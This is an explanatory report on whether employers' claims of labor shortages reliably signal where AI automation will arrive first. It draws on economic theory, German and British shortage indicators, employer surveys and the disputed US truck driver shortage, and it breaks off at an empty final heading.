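# Are claimed labor shortages reliable signals of where AI automation will land first?

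## What is a labor shortage, and what does it mean to claim one?

A labor shortage exists when employers want more workers at the going wage than are willing to work for it. Employers, trade associations and governments often report shortages in fields as different as nursing, software and trucking, and many now add that artificial intelligence (AI) or robots will do the jobs they cannot fill. If they are right, a list of hard-to-fill jobs is also a rough guide to where AI will arrive first. How reliable that guide is depends on what people mean when they report a shortage, and economists have disagreed about that since the 1950s.

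When an employer says "we cannot find workers", too few people may have the training, or too many may have retired. Alternatively, suitable people may exist but work elsewhere because of the pay on offer. The employer may also be asking the government for visas, training funds or subsidies for machines. All of these can be true at once, so it helps to distinguish shortage claims from real scarcity. A *shortage claim* is a public or survey statement by an employer, trade body or government that workers cannot be found, whether or not it is true. *Real scarcity* is a fall or lag in the supply of workers that shows in data other than employers' statements.

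Köllő, Nagy and Tóth write in *How to Define Labour Shortage* that firms' complaints of shortage in Hungary have a reason but "usually also have a purpose". They report that complaining firms ask the government for more trained engineers, shorter vocational courses, stricter rules for the unemployed and cheaper dismissals. They also cite a 2009 study of Russian industry, in which the firms that complained were less efficient than average, paid less, and did not raise pay or train more when short of staff, but were very vocal with local governments. A count of complaining firms is also a poor guide to the number of missing workers. In Hungarian industry, more than 80% of firms complained of shortage while barely 2% of posts were vacant. Both figures can be right, because a firm with one empty post in fifty may still complain, and some firms never create posts they expect to be unable to fill.

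### Excess demand, and the test by relative wages

The standard definition is close to the one above. *How Do We Know Occupational Labor Shortages Exist?* (Barnow, Trutko and Piatak, 2013) defines a shortage as a sustained imbalance in which employers want more workers than are available and willing to work at the prevailing wage and conditions, at a particular place and time. "Sustained" matters because even a healthy market has some vacancies while firms and workers look for each other. Nobody has settled how many vacancies are too many, or how long they must last, and Barnow and colleagues acknowledge that no precise line divides a shortage from a tight market.

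Some complaints of a shortage fall outside the definition. Employers used to choosing among many applicants may have to settle for someone less than ideal once the market tightens. Veneri (1999), in *Can occupational labor shortages be identified using available data?*, points out that such an employer sees a shortage even though a qualified person has taken the job. Other employers can no longer afford the workers they used to hire. Alchian, Arrow and Capron (1958), in the RAND study *An Economic Analysis of the Market for Scientists and Engineers*, give the example of the "servant shortage" of the Second World War, when households that could not pay the new, higher wage for servants said there were none (the example is reproduced in the blog post *Edmund Phelps on economic growth and skill shortages*).

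If pay can move, excess demand for workers should shrink as employers bid against each other, because higher pay attracts more workers and leads some employers to drop out. David Blank and George Stigler built a test on this in 1957, when many Americans believed that the country lacked engineers. They defined a shortage as a period in which the supply of workers grows more slowly than the number employers want at the salaries of the recent past. During such a period, pay in the occupation should rise relative to pay elsewhere. They found the reverse for engineers. According to the economist Murray Rothbard's summary in the Mises Institute's *Science, Technology, and Government*, engineers' salaries had fallen since 1939 relative to the earnings of doctors, dentists, lawyers and even manufacturing workers.

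A flat wage is good evidence against a shortage where employers set pay freely, but weak evidence where rules fix it. Veneri notes that many American school systems pay all teachers on one scale, so they cannot outbid private industry for people with mathematics degrees, even when few apply. Walter Franke and Irvin Sobel studied six skilled and technical occupations in Chicago and St. Louis in the 1960s and concluded that changes in relative wages played only a minor part in easing shortages.

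### The dynamic shortage

A shortage can also persist while pay is rising. *Dynamic Shortages and Price Rises* (Arrow and Capron, 1959) took up the same complaints about engineers and scientists and described a "dynamic shortage," in which demand keeps rising and wages lag behind it. Wages lag because firms need time to notice that they cannot hire at their current salaries and to decide on higher ones, and workers need time to hear of the higher pay and move. If demand stopped growing, pay would catch up and the vacancies would close, but as long as demand keeps growing, the salary needed to fill them keeps rising too.

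*Price-Quantity Adjustments in Multiple Markets with Rising Demands* (Arrow, 1958) works out mathematically how prices adjust when demand keeps rising. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a market starts in balance at $25 an hour with 150 people at work. Each extra dollar of hourly pay attracts ten more workers and reduces the number employers want by ten. Demand then grows by 20 jobs a year, and employers raise pay at a rate of five cents a year for every unfilled job. Vacancies climb from zero and level off at about 20, because 20 unfilled jobs raise pay by a dollar a year, which is just enough to offset the 20 new jobs. Pay keeps rising but always trails the wage that would clear the market, in the long run by a dollar. If employers reacted twice as fast, vacancies would settle at 10 and the lag at 50 cents, but pay would still rise by a dollar a year. Arrow proved that, in general,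 the long-run pace of pay increases depends only on supply and demand, and the speed at which employers react affects only how far pay lags.

Arrow's model has many linked markets, because one kind of worker can often replace another. Machines can also replace workers. Arrow wrote that where theoretical mathematicians are expensive, more computing can replace them to some extent, which raises the demand for electrical engineers.

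### The vacancies of a monopsonist

Pay rises during a dynamic shortage. Hospitals in the United States reported a shortage of nurses for decades, and the economist Donald Yett proposed in 1970 that the cause was *monopsony*, a labor market in which an employer must raise everyone's pay to hire more people and so holds down both pay and hiring. Sullivan restates the argument in *Monopsony Power in the Market for Nurses* (1989). A hospital wants more nurses at its current wage, so it may report vacancies, but it will not raise the wage to fill them because it would also have to pay every nurse it already employs more.

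Suppose a firm must pay an hourly wage of 10 + 0.1L dollars to attract L workers, and the last worker hired adds 40 − 0.1L dollars an hour to its income. With 100 workers, the firm pays each of them $20, and the hundredth adds $30. The firm would gain $9.90 an hour from one more worker at $20. But the 101st worker will come only for $20.10, and the firm must then pay the other 100 workers $20.10 as well. Hiring that worker would cost $30.10 an hour ($20.10 in wages plus $10 in raises for the others) and add only $29.90 in income, so the firm stops at 100.

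At $20 an hour, though, the firm would like to employ all 200 people who are worth at least that much to it, so its manager can truthfully report 100 unfilled jobs in a survey. Demand is flat, nobody has retired, pay isn't changing, and the manager could give the same answer every year for decades. If many firms competed for the same workers, they would employ 150 people at $25 an hour and have no such vacancies.

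The example exaggerates the number of vacancies, since a real firm is unlikely to advertise 100 jobs that it knows it cannot fill at its wage. The gap between pay and worth is more realistic: the hundredth worker is worth $10, or 50%, more than the wage. Sullivan estimated the same gap for hospitals, using changes in their caseloads to measure how much pay had to rise when they needed more nurses. The estimates were 79% over one year and 26% over three. Hospitals have less power over pay in the longer run because nurses who would not change jobs immediately over a small difference in pay may do so eventually.

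Sherwin Rosen disputed this diagnosis in 1970, arguing that nurses move in and out of work freely and can find employers other than hospitals, which should leave any one hospital with little power over wages. Studies that compared pay across cities mostly found lower pay where a few hospitals dominated, but a careful one found no link, and Sullivan judged that literature mixed at best. More recently, *Who Set Your Wage?* (Card, 2022) reports a growing consensus that firms have some power to set wages. NBER's *Monopsony Power in Labor Markets* explains that an employer can have this power without being the only one in town. Looking for a job takes time and effort, and people value the same job differently, so most workers will not leave over a few cents.

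An employer's account rarely shows which kind of shortage it describes. Econlib's *What monopsony* (2017) quotes an Indiana business owner who had three key positions open, almost a tenth of the owner's workforce, when local unemployment was about 2%. Econlib presents this as an example of how employers experience monopsony. But the owner had also raised starting wages by 20% to 30% in three years, which fits a dynamic shortage at least as well. Economic Policy Institute's *Why is real wage growth anemic?* gives complaints from firms with monopsony power little weight as evidence of a skills shortage. It looks instead for few available workers with the skill, combined with unusually strong wage growth for those who have it.

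### Shortage measured against need

People also speak of a shortage when there are fewer workers than society ought to have, such as too few teachers for classes of a certain size or too few doctors for a given population. Blank and Stigler rejected this meaning because it lacked clear criteria. Barnow and colleagues think that policy cannot do without it, especially where government holds pay down. At a low fixed rate, the market may clear, with every funded post filled, and still supply less care than the public wants. A hospital can fill every nursing post in its budget and still have fewer nurses per patient than the profession considers safe.

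When a shortage is measured against need, there may be no vacancies at all. Franke and Sobel insisted that a shortage involves posts with budgeted funds, but a shortage against need can exist without any. A claimed shortage of nurses may therefore refer to rising demand, hospitals' wage policy or a standard of care, and readers can seldom tell which from a headline number.

### What vacancies, turnover and time to fill measure

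Four measures come up in nearly every dispute over a shortage claim. The *vacancy rate* is unfilled jobs as a share of all jobs, filled and unfilled. The *turnover rate* is the number of departures in a year as a percentage of the workers employed. It can exceed 100% because the same job may be vacated several times. *Quits* are departures that workers choose, so they exclude layoffs and dismissals. They tend to rise when people see better options elsewhere. *Time to fill* is the number of days between opening a job and hiring someone for it. A long time to fill may mean that applicants are scarce, but it can also result from poor pay, high requirements or a slow personnel office.

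These measures are arithmetically related. Suppose two firms each have 100 workers and need two months to replace anyone who leaves. If 12 people leave the first firm in a year, about two posts are empty at any moment, a vacancy rate of 2%. If 60 leave the second, about ten are empty and the rate is 9%. The second firm finds replacements as easily as the first, but its manager will feel short of staff all year because people leave more often.

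That makes it risky to treat a vacancy count as a count of missing people. DePasquale, in an article on hospital mergers, cites the American Hospital Association's figure for 2007: a vacancy rate of 8.1%, "or a shortage of 116,000 nurses". This equates every open post with a nurse who does not exist. Equitable Growth's *Is there a skilled labor shortage?* (2022) takes the opposite view of the hiring troubles after the pandemic. Almost 10% of jobs in American hotels and restaurants were open, but hiring was also strong, and many workers were leaving for better pay and conditions. Barnow and colleagues would most like to know whether vacancies in each occupation are becoming more numerous and lasting longer, but when they wrote, such data did not exist for most American occupations.

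### What it means for AI to land first

"AI will land here first" is as vague as "labor shortage". It may refer to *AI exposure*, the share of a job's tasks that current AI could do or speed up, whether or not anyone uses it for them, or to *AI adoption*, the actual use of AI by a firm or its workers. Many people mean *displacement*, a fall in the number of people employed to do a job because a machine or program does it. Employers who promise that AI will "fill the gap" mean it will do work in posts that would otherwise have stayed empty, so nobody loses a job. A shortage claim could predict one of these but not another.

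A job's exposure to AI depends on its tasks and the technology, so a vacancy does not make the job easier to automate. A shortage could more plausibly lead employers to adopt AI, but that link is loose. Barnow and colleagues list eleven things a short-staffed employer may do besides recruiting harder, including using overtime, lowering entry requirements, improving pay and turning work away. Replacing labor with machinery is also on the list, but it can take years. According to Veneri, employers generally try the cheapest remedy first.

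Suppose a machine can do one worker's job for $28 an hour. In the competitive market, where workers cost $25, nobody buys it. The monopsonist does, because hiring another worker costs it about $30 an hour, including the raises for everyone else. Its best plan is now to employ 90 people at $19 an hour and use 30 machines. Ten of the machines replace workers, and the other 20 do work that nobody did before. At $19 the firm would like to employ 210 people, so it can report 120 unfilled jobs, more than before it automated.

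In the dynamic shortage, no one buys the same machine until pay, which starts at $25, passes $28 after about four years. From then on, machines meet the growth in demand. They don't displace any of the 180 people then at work, but those workers' pay stops rising. The claim of a shortage therefore comes years before adoption.

When a shortage exists only relative to need, no employer has budgeted for the missing worker, so none has money for a $28 machine either. Employers will not adopt the machine until their budgets grow or it becomes much cheaper, however strongly people claim a shortage.

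## Do shortage claims match the evidence on wages, vacancies and turnover?

If employers really cannot find workers, signs of it should appear in data other than their own statements. No single sign is conclusive, because each can appear without a shortage, and some can be missing during one.

By Blank and Stigler's test, pay in an occupation with a shortage should rise faster than pay in other occupations, unless rules hold it down. Pay may also rise for reasons unrelated to a shortage, such as a higher minimum wage.

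In a labor shortage, the vacancy rate and the time it takes to fill a job should both rise. But high turnover also raises the vacancy rate, and an employer with a bad reputation takes a long time to fill jobs in any market. Unemployment among people with the right training should be low, but it can also be low because people who lose these jobs soon switch to looking for work in other occupations.

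A labor shortage should also lengthen existing employees' hours, though a brief rush of orders has the same effect. It should lead more of them to quit for better offers. But people also quit jobs they dislike, and turnover can stay high for decades in an occupation with plenty of recruits. One side in the debate over the truck driver shortage in the United States gives this explanation.

### The German score

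Germany's Federal Employment Agency, the Bundesagentur für Arbeit, combines several such signs into a yearly score for each skilled occupation. Under the rules in its *Engpassanalyse* (2020), an occupation gets zero to three points on each of six indicators, with three being a clear sign of a shortage.

| Indicator | What earns three points | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Time to fill, counted from the date the employer wanted someone to start | A median of 80 days or more | Employers may recruit slowly, or report late that they have filled a post |
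| Registered jobseekers per registered vacancy | Fewer than two (fewer than four for the most highly qualified jobs) | Many recruits come from other occupations |
| Unemployment rate in the occupation | Below 3% | Unemployed people count only under the first occupation they ask for |
| Rise in the share of foreign workers over three years | One standard deviation or more above the average | Bad working conditions may put German workers off |
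| Share of the occupation's unemployed who find work each month | One standard deviation or more above the average | It is also high in seasonal jobs and jobs with high turnover |
| Growth in median pay over three years | One standard deviation or more above the average | Collective agreements and public rules hold pay back |

One standard deviation above the average would mark off roughly the top sixth of occupations if the values followed a bell curve.

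The agency then averages the points. It classifies an occupation as a shortage occupation if the average is 2.0 or more, and puts it on a watch list if the average is between 1.5 and 2.0. Mechatronics technicians got 16 of 18 possible points for 2018, an average of 2.7. The agency does not classify occupations with fewer than 500 employees or with data on fewer than four of the indicators, so it classified only 508 of 1,222 occupations that year.

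Pay makes up a sixth of the score. An occupation with three points on four indicators and zero on pay and foreign workers still averages 2.0, so it would qualify even though its pay had fallen well behind that of other occupations. Blank and Stigler would have treated that lag in pay as evidence against a shortage.

The number of occupations counted as having a shortage depends heavily on the thresholds used. The agency used to compare each occupation's time to fill with the average for all occupations. As vacancies everywhere stayed open longer, the threshold rose from 74 days in 2010 to 165 in 2019, so an 80-day wait was a sign of shortage in 2010 but well below average by 2019. The agency now uses fixed thresholds that start at 40 days, the median wait during the European debt crisis, when the German economy was weak and shortages were not a major topic. The new method, which also added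 indicators, found 165 shortage occupations for 2018, compared with the 81 counted that December under the old one.

The number of shortage occupations has been falling under that newer method. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Informationen der BA-Statistik für kommunale Träger* (2026), a newsletter for local authorities, gives 183 for 2023, 163 for 2024 and 157 for 2025. The agency finds difficulties concentrated in particular fields, above all nursing, health care, construction and the crafts, but no sign of a general labor shortage in Germany.

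The agency also keeps a separate score for the risk of future shortages, based partly on automation. An occupation gets three risk points if computers could do less than 25% of its work and none if they could do 75% or more. The scoring assumes that lasting shortages are most likely in jobs that machines cannot do. If that is right, some of the most persistent shortage claims will come from occupations where automation can do the least work.

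### The British judgement

The Migration Advisory Committee, a group of independent experts that advises the British government on migration, relies much less on arithmetic. To recommend which mid-skilled occupations should keep access to foreign recruits, its *Temporary Shortage List* (2026) compares changes in each occupation's wages, vacancies and hours worked since 2019 with the national trend.

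Hours are the hardest of these measures to interpret. They should rise in a shortage, but the Bundesagentur für Arbeit points out that short-staffed employers may also create part-time posts, since filling a post for half the week is better than leaving it empty. Average hours would then fall.

The Migration Advisory Committee's method once looked more like the German one. From autumn 2008 the committee had thresholds for 12 indicators. In the 2019 version, it ranked occupations by their indicators and required data on at least five, a method the Welsh Government (2020) borrowed for its own proposed list. But Alan Manning, a former chair of the committee, said it had never used the indicators mechanically.

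In 2026 the committee found that the data rarely showed a shortage conclusively. It therefore relied mainly on written cases from government departments, which drew on evidence from employers, and it thought most of that evidence was weak. Some departments forecast a shortage by assuming that demand for workers would grow while supply stayed flat. An occupation could pass with either clear data or a persuasive argument, and the committee gave borderline occupations the benefit of the doubt. Of the 46 occupations with a written case, only seven failed because the committee was not persuaded of a shortage. A place on the British list is therefore weaker evidence of a shortage than a high German score.

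### Occupations where the tests agree, and where they don't

The claimed shortage of welders in Britain is one of the better supported. The Migration Advisory Committee found that both welders' earnings and the number of job advertisements for them had generally grown faster than the national trend. If employers were just refusing to pay the going rate, there might be as many vacancies, but earnings would not have grown so fast.

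German elder care looks like an even stronger case of shortage. It scored 17 of 18 points for 2018, so it must have scored three on five indicators and two on the sixth. Its pay growth was therefore at least average, even though public rules limit pay in the care sector.

German craft workers, such as plumbers and heating engineers, are a third case in which the evidence supports the shortage claim. According to the Bundesagentur für Arbeit's *Arbeits- und Ausbildungsmarkt im Handwerk*, craft vacancies stayed open for an average of 242 days in 2025, compared with 167 days for all occupations. The number of German citizens in craft jobs has been falling for years, and the only recent growth has come from citizens of non-EU countries. Employers were registering fewer vacancies but still struggled to fill them.

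The indicators for British plasterers were mixed, and their own industry told the committee that it was shrinking. The case for a shortage depended on homes the government hopes to see built. The committee still recommended plasterers for the list, together with floorers and painters, because even a modest shortage could delay that building. Their place on the list is therefore not a sign of a current shortage.

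The evidence for a shortage is weaker for marketing associates and sales account managers. British employers had been sponsoring a good number of foreign workers for these jobs, but both occupations failed the shortage test. The data on the occupations that failed consistently pointed away from a shortage. For example, wages grew more slowly than the national average.

An accurate shortage claim can also go out of date. Software developers in Germany scored 2.5 points for 2018, among the highest for jobs that need a degree. By 2025 the agency no longer classed software development as a shortage occupation.

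The tests can also miss real shortages. German doctors without a specialism lost their shortage status when the agency changed its method. The agency suspects that its data describe these doctors badly, because many are self-employed and the data come largely from employees, registered vacancies and the unemployed.

### What employers tell surveys

Employer surveys are simpler, and their results depend heavily on the question. ManpowerGroup, a staffing company, asks employers around the world how much difficulty they have filling jobs. The National Federation of Independent Business (NFIB), which lobbies for small firms in the United States, asks owners whether they have openings they cannot fill right now. The NFIB question is closer to an official vacancy count, but it counts firms rather than jobs. Neither question specifies the wage on offer.

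In 2024, almost 60% of small and mid-sized German firms told the development bank KfW that they expected trouble filling jobs over the next five years (KfW, 2026). By the official score, 30% of German occupations were in shortage in 2025.

As with the Hungarian figures, both can be right, because the survey is forward-looking and counts firms, not jobs. If a firm recruits in six occupations and has an independent one-in-seven chance of trouble hiring in each, it has a 60% chance of trouble in at least one, and the survey cannot show which.

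Firms that expect a labor shortage do not necessarily plan to automate. About 40% of those expecting one told KfW that they would turn down orders, and 30% said they would cut production or opening hours.

Surveys do better at tracking change over time. Britain had a record one vacancy per unemployed person in 2022, but only 0.4 in early 2026. The Migration Advisory Committee cites an official survey in which the share of firms reporting worker shortages fell in almost every sector between May 2023 and May 2026. Only about a quarter of the firms surveyed responded, but the official vacancy count moved in the same direction.

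German firms seem to have kept complaining of labor shortages after some of their demand for workers had gone. The DIHK's *Report Fachkräfte 2025/2026*, based on a survey by the German chambers of commerce and industry, describes a further fall in firms' need for staff alongside continuing shortages. The chambers also asked which policies would help keep older people working, and 63% of firms favored tax advantages for employees past retirement age. The survey thus both provides data and presents firms' requests to government, much like the complaints that Köllő and colleagues studied in Hungary.

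Some researchers try to count missing workers rather than firms that report shortages. KOFA's *Jahresrückblick 2025* (2026), by a German center that advises smaller firms on recruitment, compares vacancies with suitably qualified unemployed people in each occupation. For example, if there were 100 vacancies for electricians and 40 unemployed electricians, alongside 50 vacancies for clerks and 150 unemployed clerks, 60 electrician jobs would have no matching candidate, even though unemployed people outnumbered vacancies 190 to 150. In 2025, about six in ten of the German vacancies without a match required completed vocational training.

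The shortage count is too high wherever people can change occupation. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit gives the example of administrative jobs, which employers fill with people from office work, law and the social sciences. Hardly anyone can move into a medical job from another occupation, so a gap in medicine is stronger evidence of a shortage.

### What executives tell investors

Executives of listed companies discuss their results with investors in quarterly earnings calls. Researchers can use the transcripts to compare what American employers say with official data over two decades. The St. Louis Fed's *Can Earnings Calls Be Used to Gauge Labor Market Tightness?* (2024) searched 171,208 transcripts from 6,456 firms for 16 phrases, such as "labor shortage", "wage inflation" and "personnel costs". It divided the number of mentions by the length of the transcript to get an index of labor complaints.

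They then compared the index with the number of job openings per unemployed worker, the usual measure of how tight a labor market is. The correlation from 2002 to 2023 was 0.84, where 1 would be a perfect match, so American employers as a group do complain more when workers are harder to find. Complaints peaked in late 2021 at about five times their pre-pandemic level, and openings peaked two quarters later at 1.9 per unemployed worker.

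Most of the complaints, however, are about cost. "Labor costs" and "labor cost" make up almost half of the mentions, while "labor shortage" and "labor shortages" make up only about 8%. A national index also cannot show which firms or occupations are short of workers.

In *Theory Meets Textual Analysis*, Kalyani and Ozkan studied individual firms by sorting sentences from 248,437 calls into eight topics: labor shortages, labor agreements, and higher and lower labor costs, headcount and efficiency. A sentence containing both "labor" and "shortage", in any order, counts toward the shortage topic. They read ten excerpts for each keyword and kept the keyword only if at least seven were about the topic.

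Kalyani and Ozkan then weighted each topic by its link to firms' spending on materials and bought-in services. When an extra worker becomes more expensive, a firm trying to keep costs down will rely more on these inputs, which then take up a larger share of its revenue. The researchers estimated how changes in that share were related to talk about each topic, allowing for changes in sales and employment. They used the results as weights and added up the weighted topics to get each firm's *labor cost pressure*, an estimate of how fast the cost of an additional worker is rising. This cost includes recruitment, training and bonuses as well as wages.

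In Kalyani and Ozkan's strictest version, executives' talk of higher labor costs had a weight of 3.9, with a standard error of 0.7. Talk of shortages had a weight of 2.0, with a standard error of 2.5, so its true weight could easily be zero. They therefore detected little extra information in remarks about shortages after accounting for remarks about costs. Their data end in 2019, before shortage talk rose to nearly four times its previous peak, so the estimates may understate its value. However, Harford, He and Qiu used a different measure and found that shortage talk predicts higher staff costs.

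Average labor cost pressure across firms has a correlation of 0.75 with openings per unemployed worker and tends to move about two quarters earlier. A raw count of all labor talk has no such link, probably because executives also talk about labor when laying people off, whereas nearly all of the 16 phrases in the simpler index are complaints about costs or scarcity.

The firm-level results are less encouraging for forecasters. Kalyani and Ozkan could explain less than 40% of the variation in labor cost pressure, even after accounting for each quarter's conditions among firms in the same industry and of similar size or growth. Most of the variation seems to come from a firm's own circumstances, such as the loss of key staff or a local rival that pays more. A firm may be in trouble while its industry is not, and a trade association's shortage claim may apply to few of its members.

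### Why vacancies can overstate scarcity

Because an advertisement costs little to leave up, a firm may keep one running to collect applications for later, or because nobody has taken it down. Official vacancy counts include some of these. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit found a small number of posts that employers reported as filled after more than three years, and thought it implausible that the employers had been looking all that time. This is one reason it switched from the average time to fill to the median, which such cases barely affect. In 2018 the average was 115 days and the median was 57.

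The agency also excludes vacancies at temporary work agencies. These firms build up pools of candidates, and several may register the same job, so one opening can appear as three or four. It leaves cancelled vacancies out of the time to fill as well, since an employer may cancel for lack of applicants or for lack of orders. The data also undercount vacancies, because employers register only about half of them with the agency.

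Hiring software can make a real vacancy look harder to fill than it is. Many firms use programs that reject applications without the right keywords before anyone reads them. Fofanah (2026), in *The Algorithmic Barrier*, simulated this with 1,000 artificial pairs of applicants and jobs. In 500 of the pairs, the applicant had at least 80% of the required skills, but many described them in words that differed from the job advertisement's. The keyword filter rejected 239 of these 500 qualified applicants.

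If suitable people apply every ten days on average, a filter that rejects 48% of them lengthens the average wait for one to about 19 days. The employer sees few good applicants and may sincerely report a shortage. Fofanah built differences in wording into the data, so the simulation demonstrates the mechanism but doesn't measure how common it is. A second program, which compared meanings, rejected only 51 qualified applicants but let through many more unqualified ones, so employers may have a reason to keep the stricter filter.

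### Are employers causing their own shortages?

Peter Cappelli, a management professor at the Wharton School, argued in his 2012 book *Why Good People Can't Get Jobs* that complaints of a skills gap mostly reflect how firms hire. He said firms want people who have already done the same job elsewhere, offer too little pay, have cut back on training, and use software that screens out applicants who could have learned the work. If he is right, a vacancy may stay open for months even when plenty of capable people are available.

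Employers reply that they cannot simply raise pay. The Bundesagentur für Arbeit accepts part of this. A firm risks losing its existing staff's goodwill if it offers newcomers much more, and a works council may block the offer. German unions and employers also negotiate pay by industry rather than by occupation, so an office worker's raise depends on whether the employer is a metal manufacturer or a public authority. Some firms pay more in ways that basic wage figures can miss. Kalyani and Ozkan quote a 2023 investor call in which Akumin, an American company, said it was paying more sign-on bonuses, particularly to clinical staff.

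Training is also slow, and instructors can be scarce. British metalworking employers told the Migration Advisory Committee that skilled people had little reason to become college instructors because teaching paid relatively poorly. No single firm can fix that by raising its own wages. The committee was less sympathetic to the digital sector and thought that sector's plans should have dealt more with pay, retention and mid-career training.

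In Arrow's dynamic shortage, pay keeps rising even if employers react slowly, so slow adjustment can explain a delay in pay rises but not years without any. If relative pay has been flat for five years and employers were free to raise it, Cappelli's explanation is more likely.

Employers in German nursing cannot freely raise wages to outbid their rivals, because wages depend on what hospitals and the public care insurance system pay for the service. For jobs like these, low unemployment among trained people and long times to fill vacancies are better evidence of a shortage than wages are.

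## What does the disputed truck driver shortage show?

Trucking companies in the United States have said since at least 1987 that they cannot find enough drivers, and drivers' groups have denied it for about as long. Few shortage claims can be checked against so much evidence, including decades of figures on turnover, pay and freight prices. In 2025, AI-driven trucks began hauling freight on a public highway without human drivers, so the dates of the claims can be compared with the arrival of automation.

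### The claim and its figures

The American Trucking Associations (ATA), a trade body for trucking companies, sponsored a series of reports on the driver shortage between 1987 and 2022. Its research affiliate, the American Transportation Research Institute (ATRI), asks the industry every year to rank its concerns. The shortage ranked second in both 2005 and 2023, according to the National Academies' *Driver Retention and Turnover in Long-Distance Trucking* (2024). In 2021, ATA estimated a record shortfall of just over 80,000 drivers and said it could reach 160,000 in less than ten years, according to Lockridge (2025) in *Will FMCSA's Driver-Oriented Enforcement Initiatives Affect Capacity?* By 2023 the figure had fallen to 60,000, according to FreightWaves' *ATA caves on driver shortage lie*, a hostile commentary.

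ATA has not published the method behind these numbers, so the National Academies could not check them. The numbers evidently depend on the amount of freight to haul. In 2024 ATA's chief economist, Bob Costello, said the shortage had eased "for all the wrong reasons", because demand for freight had slowed (Commercial Carrier Journal, *ATA contests new report questioning existence of driver shortage*).

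ATA changed its account in 2025. In July, Chris Spear, then its president, complained to a Senate committee about "self-serving factless claims that there is no driver shortage". Land Line's *The driver shortage* (2025), an opinion piece in the magazine of an owner-operators' association, replied that ATA needed the shortage to justify driverless trucks, 18-year-old drivers and heavier loads. By October, Costello was saying, "What we have in the United States is a quality problem around drivers". Spear agreed that the country did not lack people with commercial licenses, according to Overdrive's *DOT's Duffy killed the 'driver shortage' narrative* (2025).

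Trucking had by then been in a slump for about three years. According to the FreightWaves commentary, the number of authorized carriers had grown by 45% since 2019, while demand had grown by only 11%. In 2025 the driver shortage also dropped out of ATRI's list of top issues for the first time in the survey's 21 years.

In September 2025 the government unintentionally tested the claim when Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy moved to stop states from renewing the commercial licenses of about 200,000 foreign drivers who are not permanent residents. ATA supported the rule, according to Movin' Out's *Latest Industry News Briefs Courtesy of PTA*, and acknowledged to Overdrive that the market had excess capacity and that losing 200,000 or more drivers wouldn't hurt. Movin' Out puts these licenses at about 5% of the total, which implies some four million license holders. If the industry could spare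 200,000 drivers, it was not 80,000 short in 2025, though it may have been in 2021.

### High turnover in an ordinary occupation

ATA has repeatedly said that the shortage is mostly at long-distance truckload carriers, which employ about a fifth of heavy-truck drivers. These carriers take a full trailer from one customer to another, then send the driver wherever the next load is. The National Academies, which Congress had asked to study drivers' pay, compared turnover at these carriers with turnover in other long-distance fleets.

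| Kind of fleet | How its drivers work | Average yearly turnover | Years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large truckload carriers (revenue of $30 million or more) | From customer to customer, with irregular hours and little time at home | 92.7% | 1996–2023 |
| Small truckload carriers | The same | 77.6% | 1996–2023 |
| Less-than-truckload carriers | Between the company's own terminals, with many small shipments in one trailer | 11.8% | 2000–2022 |
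| Private fleets | For a firm that hauls its own goods, on a limited set of routes | 15% | 2005–2022 |

The truckload and less-than-truckload figures come from ATA's surveys of its members. These surveys may not be representative, but they provide the longest series on turnover in for-hire trucking.

Drivers in for-hire trucking leave the occupation at a normal rate. In a 2019 study published by the Bureau of Labor Statistics, Burks and Monaco used national data for 2003 to 2017 and found that about 82% of these drivers stayed in the occupation from one year to the next. About 18% of all American workers change occupation in a year. If too few people were willing to drive trucks, one might expect more drivers to leave. Most truckload turnover therefore seems to consist of drivers moving from one trucking job to another.

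Turnover can be so high even when most drivers stay put. A carrier with 100 trucks might keep the same driver in 70 of them all year, while in each of the other 30 three drivers quit one after another. It would have 90 departures, a turnover rate of 90%. Such a carrier is always recruiting, even if replacements are easy to find, and the National Academies think this constant need for replacements persuaded truckload carriers that drivers were scarce.

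Pay doesn't support the claim of a long-running shortage either. The National Academies applied Blank and Stigler's test of relative pay by comparing hourly earnings in long-distance truckload firms with those in residential construction, which competes for similar workers. From 2006 to 2024, construction generally paid about $5 to $10 an hour more, except during the recovery from the Great Recession, when the gap nearly closed before widening. The comparison is rough because the data cover all the firms' employees, including office staff. Burks and Monaco found that truck drivers earned somewhat more per year than other blue-collar workers, but drivers also work long hours.

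A shortage can outlast a pay rise if training is slow, as it is for doctors. But most courses for a heavy-truck license take only six or seven weeks, so higher pay should bring in new drivers within months. Freight prices suggest that it does. Between 2014 and 2024, every period of rising prices was followed by one of falling prices, as carriers added trucks and drivers or demand cooled. The National Academies concluded that claims of a long-term driver shortage were "spurious". They did not rule out short ones, and ATA's record 2021 figure came during a large spike in freight demand. ATA's projection that the gap would double was weaker than the figure itself.

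### Why carriers put up with turnover

High turnover is expensive because carriers must keep recruiting and training drivers, and new drivers crash more often. A carrier could keep more of its drivers by paying them more, or by choosing loads that take them home regularly. But choosing loads this way means more empty miles and missed loads, and either remedy may cost more than it saves.

Suppose a carrier pays 100 drivers $60,000 each and loses 90 a year. A 35% raise would cost it $2.1 million a year. If the raise halved departures, the carrier would break even only if each of the 45 avoided departures would have cost about $47,000 in recruitment, training and accidents.

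In 1997, J.B. Hunt, then the second-largest long-distance truckload carrier, raised pay per mile by 35% and hired only experienced drivers. Turnover and crashes both fell by about half, yet within five years the company had gone back to its old starting rates. This is only one company, but in a 2023 model by Burks and colleagues, a typical truckload carrier also keeps its costs lowest by restraining pay, dispatching drivers wherever they are needed and accepting that many will quit.

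Competition makes it hard for a carrier to pay more for loyal drivers and pass the cost on to customers. One person with a leased truck can enter the business, and many customers buy haulage in electronic auctions where the lowest bid wins. Monopsony is also an unlikely explanation for the unfilled jobs, because tens of thousands of carriers compete for drivers.

If a driver shortage were the main cause of turnover at truckload carriers, their turnover should have fallen close to the level of other fleets when work was scarce. In 2009 and 2010, during and after the Great Recession, it fell to 39% at large carriers and 35% at small ones, still far above the usual rate in other long-distance fleets. After the third quarter of 2012, it rose back to 106% at large carriers and 94% at small ones.

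ATA objected that the National Academies had ignored driver quality. Drivers must meet age limits, pass drug and alcohol tests and have a clean driving record, while construction workers don't face these requirements. Carriers told ATA that they had enough applicants but too few who qualified, and some said they rejected 90% of applicants. ATA also noted that long-distance drivers are away from home for long periods.

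Strict qualification rules do reduce the supply of drivers. But if qualified drivers had been scarce for decades, carriers should have bid up their pay, and the comparison with construction shows no sign that they did. The 90% figure also exaggerates the problem, since one unqualified person can apply to ten carriers and account for ten rejections. Drivers should earn more than construction workers to make up for time away from home, so their low pay is even harder to reconcile with a shortage.

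### Is the claim better founded in 2026?

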